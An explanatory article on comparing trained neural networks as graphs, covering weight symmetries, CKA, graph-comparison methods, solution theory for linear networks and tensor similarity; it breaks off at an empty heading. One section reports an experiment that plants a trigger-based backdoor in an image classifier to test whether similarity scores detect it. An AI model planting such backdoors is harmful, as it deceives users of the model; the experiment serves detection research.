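# Comparing trained neural networks as graphs

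## What it means to compare two trained networks as graphs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers inside it. It takes an input, such as the brightness values of an image, and produces an output, such as a probability for each of ten kinds of object. Between the two lie layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the units of the next layer take it as their input. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. A network with one hidden layer computes

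$$f(x) = a^\top \sigma(Wx + b) + \beta,$$

where $W$ holds the weights into the hidden units, $b$ their biases, $\sigma$ is the ReLU, $a$ holds the weights out of the hidden units and $\beta$ is the bias of the output.

Training starts from random weights and biases and changes them a little at a time, so that the network's outputs on a set of examples come closer to the desired ones. The random choices depend on a seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights but often have about the same accuracy, which raises the question of whether the two networks have learned the same thing. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the scores that researchers use to answer this question. It lists uses such as studying how width and depth affect a network, choosing models to combine in an ensemble, and checking knowledge distillation,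 in which one model learns to imitate another.

Some of these scores are computed by turning each network into a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and measuring how similar the two graphs are. The graph is meant to keep what matters about a network and drop what is accidental, such as the order in which the units are stored.

### Why subtracting the weights says little

A more obvious method is to line up the two lists of weights and subtract. A small network shows what goes wrong. It has one input $x$, two hidden ReLU units, one output and no biases. Unit A has input weight 2 and output weight 1. Unit B has input weight −1 and output weight 3. For $x = 1$, unit A has activation 2 and unit B has activation 0, so the output is 2. For $x = -1$, unit A has activation 0 and unit B has activation 1, so the output is 3.

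If unit A instead has weight 4 in and 0.5 out, its activation for $x = 1$ doubles to 4, the outgoing weight halves it, and the output is still 2. Unit A is still zero for negative inputs, so the function is unchanged, as it would be with weights of 2,000 in and 0.001 out. The distance between the original and rescaled networks, measured as the square root of the summed squared weight differences, is about 2.06. A network in which unit A has weight 2 in and −1 out is closer to the original by this measure, at a distance of exactly 2, although its output has the wrong sign for every positive input.

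Swapping the two units makes the distance between weight lists even more misleading. If unit B is stored first and unit A second, each with its own weights, the network adds the same two contributions in the other order, so its output stays the same. Yet the swapped list is about 5.1 away from the original, while the list for a network whose weights are all zero, which computes nothing, is only 3.9 away.

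Such changes, which alter the weights but not the function, are called symmetries. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that for a single ReLU unit with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $a$, replacing $(w, b, a)$ by $(\alpha w, \alpha b, a/\alpha)$ leaves the network's function unchanged for any positive $\alpha$. This works because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh lack this property, so rescaling fails for them. Reordering the units of a layer works for any activation function, provided they all share it.

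A network has a very large number of equivalent copies. A hidden layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, and each ordering has a continuous range of rescalings. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the space of all weights as divided into equivalence classes, each containing the many settings that encode one function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) shows that each rescalable unit in a ReLU network removes one degree of freedom, so the functions of a network with $S$ parameters and $H$ such units vary with only $S - H$ degrees of freedom. For example, the toy network has four weights and two hidden units, so two numbers determine its function, the slope to the left of zero and the slope to the right.

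Reordering and rescaling do not account for every difference in weights between networks that compute the same function, so one cannot always compare two networks by undoing both and subtracting. Deng and colleagues proved that these are the only symmetries of a ReLU network that apply across the whole space of weights, at least among quasianalytic maps, a broad class of very smooth ones. But particular settings of the weights can have extra freedom. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a single ReLU unit whose incoming weight is zero. It always outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, yet no reordering or positive rescaling turns one setting into the other. A unit that never activates can also have any outgoing weights without affecting the network's output.

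Other architectures have other symmetries. In a tanh network, one can flip the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Zhao and colleagues note that one can reorder the heads of a layer. Inside each head, one can also multiply the matrix that forms the queries by any invertible matrix if the matrix that forms the keys absorbs the inverse, which allows far more freedom than rescaling each unit by one positive number.

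In *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks*, Kofinas and colleagues (2024) represent a network as a graph by making each unit a node, each weight a value on an edge and each bias a value on a node. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image, each channel becomes a node. Reordering the hidden units then gives the same graph with its nodes renamed. Reordering the input or output units does change the function, as when the "cat" and "dog" outputs are exchanged, so they give each of those nodes its own marker.

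Renaming nodes cannot undo rescaling, which in the toy network turns the edge of weight 2 into an edge of weight 4 and the edge of weight 1 into an edge of weight 0.5. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) says that earlier networks built to read other networks' weights accounted for reordering at most, and it adds a separate design component to handle rescaling. A cruder remedy is to bring every unit's incoming weights to a standard size before drawing the graph, or to compare the products of weights along paths, since 2 × 1 and 4 × 0.5 are equal. A score on raw edge weights that does neither can show a difference between two networks that compute the same function.

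### Three meanings of "the same function"

People who say that two networks have learned the same function may mean that their outputs agree on a test set. This is the easiest claim to check, but also the weakest. If we delete unit B from the toy network, the remaining network outputs $2x$ for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. It matches the original perfectly on a test set of positive numbers but differs on every negative number. Real test sets have a milder form of this weakness. Klabunde and colleagues point out that high agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy to classify, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal differences. Equal accuracy shows even less, because two classifiers that are each right on 90% of a test set can disagree on 20% of it if they make their mistakes on different images.

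In mathematics, saying that two networks compute the same function usually means that their outputs agree on every possible input. Deng and colleagues define functional equivalence this way, as $f_1(x) = f_2(x)$ for all $x$ in the input domain. A single disagreement disproves equivalence, but testing a finite sample generally can't prove it. Equivalence is usually proved from the weights, for instance by showing that one network is a reordered and rescaled copy of the other. Zhao and colleagues also distinguish symmetries that preserve the outputs on all data from those that preserve them only on a given batch.

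The strictest meaning is that the networks compute their outputs in the same way internally. One person may work out 15 × 12 as 150 + 30 and another as 120 + 60, and their methods will give the same answer for every product. Proofs and experiments show that networks can differ like this. There is no single definition of "the same way", because it depends on which internal differences count. The rescaled unit A has activations twice as large as the original unit A. Hardly anyone would call that a different computation, but we need an explicit rule to ignore it, and researchers disagree about how many differences such a rule should ignore.

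Two kinds of measurement correspond to these meanings. Functional similarity is how alike two networks' outputs are on a stated set of inputs, and representational similarity is how alike their internal activations are on the same inputs. However, *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026), an opinion article, also counts agreement between internal activations as functional similarity. The techniques for measuring the two are not interchangeable. Outputs have a fixed meaning, so the first column of each model's output table stands for the same class. Hidden units have no such labels, and representational scores usually disregard their order. If such a score is applied to outputs, two models that put all their probability on different classes come out as equivalent, as Klabunde and colleagues observe.

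If two networks' outputs differ a great deal, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. The reverse does not hold, since dissimilar representations can lead to similar outputs. A high representational similarity score does not guarantee similar outputs either, because the score may not reflect a difference that matters in those networks. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that one cannot in general expect scores for representational similarity and output similarity to correlate.

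### What the nodes can be

"The graph of a network" can refer to quite different objects, depending on what the nodes are. In the last two columns of the table, we apply the two changes from the toy example.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Effect of swapping two hidden units | Effect of rescaling one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight graph | Units | Trained weights | Names change | Edge weights change |
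| Correlation graph | Units | How strongly activity rises and falls together | Names change | None |
| Neighbour graph | Inputs | Links to the k inputs that the model represents most similarly | None | Edges can change |
| Circuit | Units responsible for one behaviour | Connections among them | Names change | None, if the edges record effects on the output |
| Graph of models | Whole models | Similarity of outputs | None | None |

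The weights in a weight graph contain everything that training added. The wiring is the same for every network of one architecture, so it doesn't determine which function a network computes. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* gives the example of a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, which can compute the logical functions AND, OR or XOR depending only on its weights and biases. A weight graph also needs no data, whereas the other kinds of graph all depend on inputs that somebody chose, and different inputs can give a different graph.

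The correlation graph connects two units according to how their activations vary together over many inputs. Doubling all of a unit's activations doesn't change its correlations, so the graph needs no correction for rescaling. The drawback is that two units can be correlated without either influencing the other.

In a neighbour graph the nodes are inputs, for example a thousand photographs. Both models receive the same photographs, so each node in one graph corresponds to the node for the same photograph in the other, and the order of the hidden units doesn't matter. Rescaling the hidden units can still change the graph. In the toy network, the inputs 0, 0.4 and −1 produce the hidden activations (0, 0), (0.8, 0) and (0, 1), so the nearest neighbour of input 0 is 0.4. If unit A's weights are changed to 4 in and 0.5 out, the activations for 0.4 become (1.6, 0), and the nearest neighbour of input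 0 is now −1, although the network computes exactly the same function.

A circuit is a small part of a network that a researcher identifies as responsible for one behaviour, either by attribution (assigning each part a number for its contribution to the output) or by ablation (disabling parts and observing how the output changes). Circuits within a single model are straightforward to compare because head 3 of layer 5 is the same component whichever behaviour one studies. Across two models trained from different random seeds, that label doesn't identify corresponding heads, so researchers have to match the heads before comparing circuits.

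In a graph of models, each node is a complete network, and an edge or branch represents how similar two networks' outputs are. The result is a map or family tree of a population of networks, made without examining their internals.

### Three ways to compare two graphs

Two trained networks are almost never identical as graphs, even when the names of their nodes are ignored, so useful methods measure how similar they are instead of testing for an exact match. *Comparing methods for comparing networks* (Tantardini, Ieva and colleagues, 2019) reviews such methods for many kinds of networks, from trade to biology, and sorts them by whether the correspondence between nodes is known in advance.

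If we know which nodes in one graph correspond to which nodes in the other, we can compare the graphs edge by edge. The review's example is two airlines that serve the same European airports, which can be compared by how much their lists of flights overlap. The simplest method represents each graph as an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every node and the edge weights as entries, and subtracts one matrix from the other. Since some edges matter more than others, a refinement called DeltaCon compares how strongly each pair of nodes is connected through paths of all lengths.

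If the correspondence is unknown, as with the hidden units of two networks trained from different seeds, one can search for it first. A standard way to score the result is graph edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turn one graph into a copy of the other (Tüzen, Langseth and Nørvåg, 2026, *Scaling Graph Similarity Learning with Graph Neural Networks*). Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the graphs grow, and Tüzen et al. put the practical limit at 16 nodes. A single layer of an ordinary network has more units than that, so people usually use approximate matchings or narrow the search with other information about the units.

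Summary statistics avoid the search. One computes a few numbers for each graph, such as the average distance between nodes, the tendency of a node's neighbours to be neighbours of each other, or the frequency of every possible pattern of three to five nodes, and compares them. This works for graphs of different sizes, and renaming the nodes has no effect. But Tantardini and colleagues warn that similar values of the simple global statistics do not imply similar structures. Their airline example shows a related limit, since two airlines can have the same star-shaped network but fly different routes because one is centred on Amsterdam and the other on Berlin. This is a serious reservation for neural networks, because two networks trained on unrelated tasks could well have weight graphs with similar statistics.

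The remaining option is to train a model on pairs of graphs with known similarity so that it can predict the similarity of new pairs. The model is typically a graph neural network, which updates each node's description from those of its neighbours. Tüzen and colleagues built one that turns each graph into a short list of numbers and scores a pair from those lists. It remained accurate on graphs of more than 150,000 nodes. Nobody can compute the true edit distance for graphs of that size, so they made the training pairs by editing real graphs a known number of times. That number is an upper limit on the edit distance and may be larger than the true value. A learned score reflects only what its training labels measured, so a model trained on edit distance predicts edit distance, which may have nothing to do with what the two neural networks compute.

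### Jaccard overlap and CKA

Two formulas come up again and again in experiments on network similarity. Jaccard overlap compares two sets $A$ and $B$ by dividing the number of items they share by the number of items in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The overlap between two sets runs from 0 for no shared items to 1 for identical sets. For two circuits, the items are edges. For two neighbour graphs, they are the neighbours of one input, and the usual procedure, given by Klabunde and colleagues, is to compute the overlap for every input and take the average. If each model lists ten neighbours and five are the same, the lists contain fifteen different items, so the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33, not 0.5. The meaning of 0.33 depends on how many candidates there were. Among 1,000 inputs, two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 items on average, so 0.33 is strong agreement.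 Among 20 inputs, they would share about five, so 0.33 is no better than chance.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole representations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a score for neural networks. Run the same inputs through both models. Let $X$ be the table of activations from a layer of one model, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ be the table from a layer of the other. Subtract from each column its average. Then the linear version of CKA, which they used for most of their results, is

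$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

Each model gets a table of how similarly it represents every pair of inputs, and the score measures how far the two tables agree. The numerator sums the products of matching entries in the two tables, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. The score is 1 when the tables are the same up to a constant factor, and 0 when no unit in one layer has any linear correlation with any unit in the other. The two layers may have different numbers of units, since only the inputs have to correspond. A neighbour graph comes from the same sort of table but keeps only the k largest entries in each row.

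CKA stays the same if one reorders the units, rotates the whole representation or multiplies all activations by the same number. Others had argued that a similarity score should not change under any invertible linear transformation, because the next layer could always undo it. Kornblith and colleagues proved that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such a score is the same for every representation in which the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent. They also objected that training is sensitive to these transformations.

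A drawback of their narrower rule is that rescaling a single unit can change CKA. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the toy network has a CKA of 0.99 with a copy in which unit A has an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. If those weights are 0.02 and 100 instead, CKA falls to 0.46, even though the copy still computes exactly the same function. Units this unbalanced are probably rare in practice, because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training, favours a balance between incoming and outgoing weights. For cases where rescaling matters, Klabunde and colleagues mention a variant of CKA that is unaffected by the symmetries of ReLU networks.

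CKA became a standard measure because it passed a test that earlier scores had failed. When the same architecture is trained from two random starting points, the fifth layer of one network should resemble the other network's fifth layer more than its second. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA identifies the corresponding layers, even between networks of different widths, while scores based on canonical correlation do not. CKA compares activations on one chosen set of inputs, so close agreement with CKA shows that a graph method tracks activations. The method's relation to the networks' outputs must be tested separately. When there are fewer inputs than units, Klabunde and colleagues advise using a bias-corrected version of the formula.

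## Two networks can compute the same function with different internals

A two-layer linear network has one hidden layer and no ReLU or biases. It multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get hidden activations $h = W_1x$, then multiplies those by $W_2$ to get the output. The single matrix $W_2W_1$ computes the same function, so nobody would build such a network for practical use. But the network is simple enough to work out exactly how far its hidden layer can vary while the function stays fixed, as Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) did in *Not all solutions are created equal*.

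The basic move is to pick any invertible matrix $A$, replace $W_1$ by $AW_1$ and replace $W_2$ by $W_2A^{-1}$. The output stays the same because the two new factors cancel:

$$(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)x = W_2W_1x.$$

The hidden activations change from $h$ to $Ah$. Rescaling a ReLU unit is a special case in which $A$ only scales individual units, but here $A$ can also mix them.

For example, let $W_1$ and $W_2$ both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that the network returns its input. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have hidden activations at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. Now choose

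$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-10\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new hidden activations are (1, 0) and (10, 1), which point in almost the same direction. The second layer turns (10, 1) back into (10 − 10, 1) = (0, 1), so the network still returns its input. The table of dot products between the two inputs' hidden activations has changed:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\longrightarrow\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\10&101\end{pmatrix}.$$

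The cosine similarity has gone from 0 to 0.995. With −10 in place of 10 it would be −0.995, and other choices give anything in between. In general, if $H$ holds the hidden activations with one column per input, applying $A$ changes the similarity matrix from $H^\top H$ to $H^\top A^\top A H$. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if $A$ is a rotation or reflection. CKA and neighbour graphs are both computed from a similarity matrix like this, so both can change while the function stays the same.

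We can just as easily build two networks with identical hidden layers that compute different functions. If we keep $W_1$ and negate $W_2$, the hidden layers stay the same, but every nonzero output changes sign.

### Four kinds of solution

Braun and colleagues considered every pair of matrices that reaches the lowest possible squared error on the training data. These solutions can vary in more ways than the matrix $A$ alone allows. The hidden layer can carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, provided that $W_2$ cancels them, and it can treat input directions that never occur in the training data in any way. The table shows how much of this variation remains under different extra requirements, where $X$ is the matrix of training inputs.

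| Solution | Extra requirement | Do the training data determine the hidden similarity matrix? | Noise it withstands best |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | No | Neither kind, in general |
| Least-squares | Smallest $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ | No | Input noise |
| Minimum representation norm | Smallest $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Yes | Weight noise |
| Minimum weight norm | Smallest $\lVert W_1\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Yes | Input noise, and weight noise too if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance |

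All least-squares solutions have the same product $W_2W_1$, so they agree on every input, not just the training data. Their hidden layers are still almost arbitrary. To show this, Braun and colleagues used a task in which a network learns where 16 items belong in a hierarchy (a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal). They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the hidden activations of the 16 items, plotted together, form a picture of an elephant. That network's similarity matrix has a clear structure unrelated to the hierarchy.

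Requiring good generalization does not rule out the elephant, because error on new data depends only on the outputs, and the swap with $A$ leaves all of them unchanged. Requiring robustness to input noise does not rule it out either, because such noise raises the expected error by an amount proportional to $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$, which the swap also leaves unchanged.

Noise in the weights, by contrast, adds error that depends on the network's internals, because the hidden activations multiply any noise in $W_2$ and $W_2$ multiplies any noise in $W_1$. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error grows with $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$. In the example above, this sum is 4 for the original network and 204 for the altered one. Only the solutions with minimum representation norm minimize the sum, and they all share one similarity matrix. If the training inputs are linearly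 independent, that matrix is the square root of the matrix of dot products between the targets, so items with similar targets have similar hidden activations.

These differences affect similarity scores. Braun and colleagues let the weights of small networks drift at random among solutions of one type and compared pairs of networks along the way. For each pair, they correlated the two networks' tables of distances between hidden activations, a standard method in neuroscience. When a least-squares solution was involved, the correlation varied unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Between minimum-norm solutions it was constant, but networks of the two minimum-norm types did not match each other perfectly even when they computed the same function. Braun and colleagues also measured how well linear regression predicts one network's activations from the other's.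 That score depended mostly on the types of solution and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function.

### Networks with nonlinear units

Nobody has a complete description of the solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Then they altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. Keeping these predictions the same doesn't guarantee that the network computes the same function, because the probabilities behind them and the predictions on other images could change.

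They also tried changes that leave the network's outputs exactly the same, such as rescaling units, adding "nuisance" units whose outgoing weights are zero, or duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Another change alters the first layer only in input directions absent from the training data, which preserves the outputs on those data but not on all inputs. Such changes were enough to give the network a similarity matrix unrelated to the task.

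They applied these four changes to networks from eight random starting points, and the results resembled the linear theory's predictions. Input noise hurt only the networks with altered responses to unseen directions. Weight noise hurt the rescaled networks and those with nuisance or duplicated units more than it hurt the originals. Duplication did less damage because the noise in the copies partly averages out. With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error, so a low test error is little evidence of which of these hidden layers a network has.

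The final layer of a classifier is less free than this suggests, at least if outputs match exactly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies models that score each possible answer by the dot product of a vector for the input and a vector for the answer, then turn the scores into probabilities. Many language models work this way. If two such models give identical probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map must take one model's input vectors to the other's, which is the same freedom that $A$ has in a linear network.

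Real networks only ever agree approximately, and nearly identical probabilities guarantee much less than identical ones. Suppose one model places its cluster of cat images next to dogs and another places it next to trucks. If both are almost certain that each cat is a cat, their probabilities barely differ, because they disagree only about the tiny probabilities of wrong answers. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, can shrink towards zero even when no linear map connects the input vectors. They also found substantial dissimilarity between some models that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

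### Why trained networks can still look alike

Networks trained from different seeds often have similar hidden layers. This is consistent with the theory above, which describes which solutions exist, not which ones training finds. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), updates the weights after each small batch of examples. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) approximated its effect as a bias toward solutions with small gradients. Under that approximation, they proved that two deep linear networks end up with the same similarity matrix in every pair of layers, up to a constant factor. This holds even if the networks differ in width and depth and one receives a linearly transformed version of the other's inputs. Almost all solutions with the same training error lack these matching similarity matrices.

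For a two-layer network whose target noise is equally strong in every output, the gradient penalty has the same form as the extra error from weight noise in Braun and colleagues' analysis, so both favour the same solutions. In support of the prediction, *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports that two deep linear networks, trained independently on randomly transformed MNIST images, became aligned in every pair of layers.

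However, the effect is fragile. Ziyin and Chuang show that training with infinitely small steps removes it, because the hidden layers then depend on the starting weights. Weight decay also removes it when the two networks receive differently transformed inputs. The proof covers only linear networks, and Ziyin and Chuang cite a CKA of around 0.2 for real models, far below the perfect score of 1. Still, the effect means a high similarity score between two networks may result more from how they were trained than from the function they share.

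### When similar representations do imply similar function

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) proved that representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task derived from the input. Braun and colleagues concluded that two networks can have similar representations without similar functions. The two papers define representational and functional similarity differently, so these results do not necessarily contradict each other.

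Almudévar and Ortega define similarity in terms of information. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two networks' representations of an input $X$, and let $Y$ be the correct answer to some task. Write $I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)$ for the information about $Y$ that $Z_2$ adds beyond what $Z_1$ contains. The representations are functionally similar for that task if $I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)$ and $I(Z_1;Y\mid Z_2)$ are both zero, so that neither contains information about the answer that the other lacks. They are representationally similar if the same holds with $X$ in place of $Y$. Representational similarity implies functional similarity for any task whose answer the input determines, because a representation that adds nothing about the input cannot add anything about that answer.

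Braun and colleagues instead mean by function the output that a network actually produces, and they judge representations by the similarity matrix. The two toy cases show what follows:

- The network with $W_2$ flipped in sign has the same hidden layer as the original and the opposite outputs. Braun and colleagues would say that its function differs. For Almudévar and Ortega the two are functionally similar, because a new final layer could extract the same answers from either.
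- The network altered by $A$ has the same outputs as the original and a different similarity matrix. For Almudévar and Ortega the two hidden layers are representationally similar, because each can be recovered exactly from the other.

So the results do not conflict. Both papers also agree that two networks can compute the same function with different representations, since one may discard irrelevant input details that the other keeps.

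Almudévar and Ortega also give a version that limits which maps can translate one representation into the other. Their score is the share of variance in one representation that the best permitted map predicts from the other, in whichever direction gives the lower share. If the inputs to the toy network have uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, the original and altered hidden layers score 1 when any linear map is allowed, but only 0.51 when the map can only rotate, reflect and scale uniformly. Anyone who reports that two layers are similar has therefore chosen which maps to allow, perhaps without noticing. In fully connected networks, CKA closely followed the stricter version of the score, with an $R^2$ of 0.937.

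A test of the theory used 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. For each pair, a trained "stitcher", a small map, fed one network's activations into the rest of the other network. The measure of success was the stitched network's accuracy divided by the original accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability that this ratio exceeded 0.95. But the ratio often exceeded 0.95 even when similarity was low, and stitching frequently worked in one direction and failed in the other. A single successful stitch is therefore weak evidence that two layers are similar. The study included no transformers. The theorem covers only perfect similarity, so it gives no guarantee for a similarity of, say, 0.8.

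### Tensor similarity

Another option is to compare the weights directly, after removing the differences that do not affect the function. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, do this with a score called tensor similarity. It applies to networks that compute polynomials. Their main building block is the bilinear layer, in which each hidden unit takes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them together:

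$$f(x) = D\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big).$$

Here $L$ and $R$ hold the weights of the two sums, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $D$ holds the outgoing weights. An extra input fixed at 1 supplies the constant and linear terms. The method also covers a form of attention that multiplies two linear attention patterns instead of applying the usual softmax.

Two polynomials agree everywhere exactly when their coefficients match, so we can compare them by their coefficients. Suppose one unit has weights (1, 0) in $L$ and (0, 1) in $R$, so it computes $x_1x_2$. Another has weights (0, 2) in $L$ and (0.5, 0) in $R$, so it computes $2x_2 \times 0.5x_1$, which is also $x_1x_2$. The cosine similarity between their weight lists is 0, but their coefficients are identical once we multiply out the polynomials and treat $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ as the same term.

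Tensor similarity is the cosine similarity between such tables of coefficients, or tensors. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a score of 1 means that one function is a positive multiple of the other. Doubling all of a classifier's output scores therefore doesn't change its tensor similarity to another network, although it makes the predicted probabilities more extreme. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also show how to weight the coefficients so that the comparison is equivalent to averaging over random Gaussian inputs, without sampling any.

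Writing out the coefficients soon becomes impossible. Three bilinear layers with 128 inputs give a polynomial of degree 8, whose tensor has about $8\times10^{16}$ entries for each output. The method avoids this by working through both networks one layer at a time. It keeps a small matrix $G$ whose entries measure how similar each unit's polynomial in one network is to each unit's polynomial in the other. $G$ starts as the identity matrix, since the inputs are the same. With primes marking the second network, each bilinear layer updates it to

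$$G_{\text{new}} = D\big[(LGL'^\top)\odot(RGR'^\top)+(LGR'^\top)\odot(RGL'^\top)\big]D'^\top.$$

The second product inside the brackets accounts for units in which $L$ and $R$ are swapped. After the last layer, the sum of the diagonal of $G$ is the inner product of the two networks. Running the same procedure on each network paired with itself gives the lengths needed to turn this into a cosine. For the two units above, the first product is 0 and the second is 1, and the final score is 1.

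For a single layer this removes every symmetry, but for deeper networks it does not. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that treating all orderings of the inputs as equivalent would require the full tensor, so the recursion treats them as equivalent only within each layer. For example, a two-layer network that computes $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$ and another that computes $(x_1x_3)(x_2x_4)$ compute the same function, but no first-layer unit in one matches any in the other, so $G$ and the score are both zero. For deep networks, a score of 1 still proves that the functions are proportional, but a low score does not prove that they differ. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call the recursive computation "a very tight approximation" in a blog post also titled *When Are Two Networks the Same?*.

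### The grokking and backdoor experiments

Grokking is a jump in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has memorized its training examples. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single bilinear layer to add numbers modulo 113 and compared checkpoints saved during training. The similarity scores formed three blocks, corresponding to the initial network, the memorizing network and the final solution. The scores also showed that the network kept reorganizing after its validation accuracy had become perfect. The wave frequencies it uses for addition settled only near the end of training, when the loss also reached its lowest point.

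The backdoor experiment compares the score with other scores more directly. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training after stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the images and relabelling those images as 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of stamped images, while its test accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. For each score, they took the average similarity between checkpoints from the same training period and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints from different periods. A larger difference means the score separates the two periods more clearly.

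| Score | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best if one already knows the trigger, and barely works otherwise. The 0.43 also depends on hindsight. The blog post *When Are Two Networks the Same?* acknowledges that choosing the output for 9 in advance would be cheating, although attribution would mostly have pointed to it. The fair comparison is therefore 0.24 against 0.15, a real but modest lead over comparing weights. These checkpoints come from a single training run, in which units keep their positions, so comparing weights is easier here than it would be between networks trained from two seeds.

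In another experiment, the same kind of classifier learned the digits 0 to 8, then learned 9, and then trained without 9 until it forgot that digit. Tensor similarity grouped the network that had forgotten 9 with the earlier ones that had never seen it. This pattern was much weaker in CKA on the outputs. The researchers also isolated the change that learning 9 had caused in a network with a different seed. Tensor similarity to that change fell when the first network forgot 9 and recovered when it relearned the digit, which is some evidence that the score works across seeds.

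Because tensor similarity covers all inputs, it also counts behaviour that never matters in practice. In a test with nine kinds of input data, its correlation with output similarity was above 0.9 for eight, but only 0.61 for the ninth, in which one of the four inputs was always −10 and many weights therefore had no influence on the answer. A reader of the blog post raised a similar concern about language models, where much of the measured difference could come from random strings of text. One of the researchers replied that they want the score to reflect such differences, and that one could adapt the weighting to a particular dataset.

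The score cannot be applied to ordinary transformers because softmax attention, the usual activation functions and normalization layers that divide by the size of the activations are not polynomials. These models therefore have no finite table of coefficients to compare. The largest model in the experiments was a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about 2.9 million parameters. It used the multiplied attention patterns described above and a single scaling factor in place of standard normalization. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that polynomial models can perform about as well as standard ones, but to use the score on an existing language model, someone would first have to train a polynomial replacement for it.

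## Matching neurons and attention heads between networks

To compare two networks trained from different seeds unit by unit, we first have to decide which unit in one corresponds to which unit in the other. This is a problem on a bipartite graph, with one network's units as the nodes on the left and the other's as the nodes on the right. Each edge between them has a number for how similar the two units are, such as the correlation between their activations over many inputs or the similarity of their weights.

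Suppose that two layers of three units each have these correlations:

| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| L2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| L3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Matching each left unit to its best partner pairs L1 and L2 with R1 and L3 with R3, leaving R2 unmatched, for a total of 2.35. Graph theorists call this a semi-matching. A one-to-one matching must use every unit exactly once, and the best one pairs L1 with R2, L2 with R1 and L3 with R3, for a total of 2.25. Taking the strongest edge first pairs L1 with R1, which leaves only R2 for L2, at 0.2, and the total drops to 1.7. Finding the best one-to-one matching is called the assignment problem, and fast exact algorithms solve it without trying every ordering.

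A stricter rule keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. This matches L1 with R1 and L3 with R3, and leaves L2 and R2 unmatched. A semi-matching can hide that several units share one counterpart, while a one-to-one matching assigns partners even to units that have no real counterpart. For layers of unequal width, *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses a soft matching, in which a unit can divide its weight among several partners. When the widths are equal, this reduces to the best one-to-one matching.

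### Convergent learning

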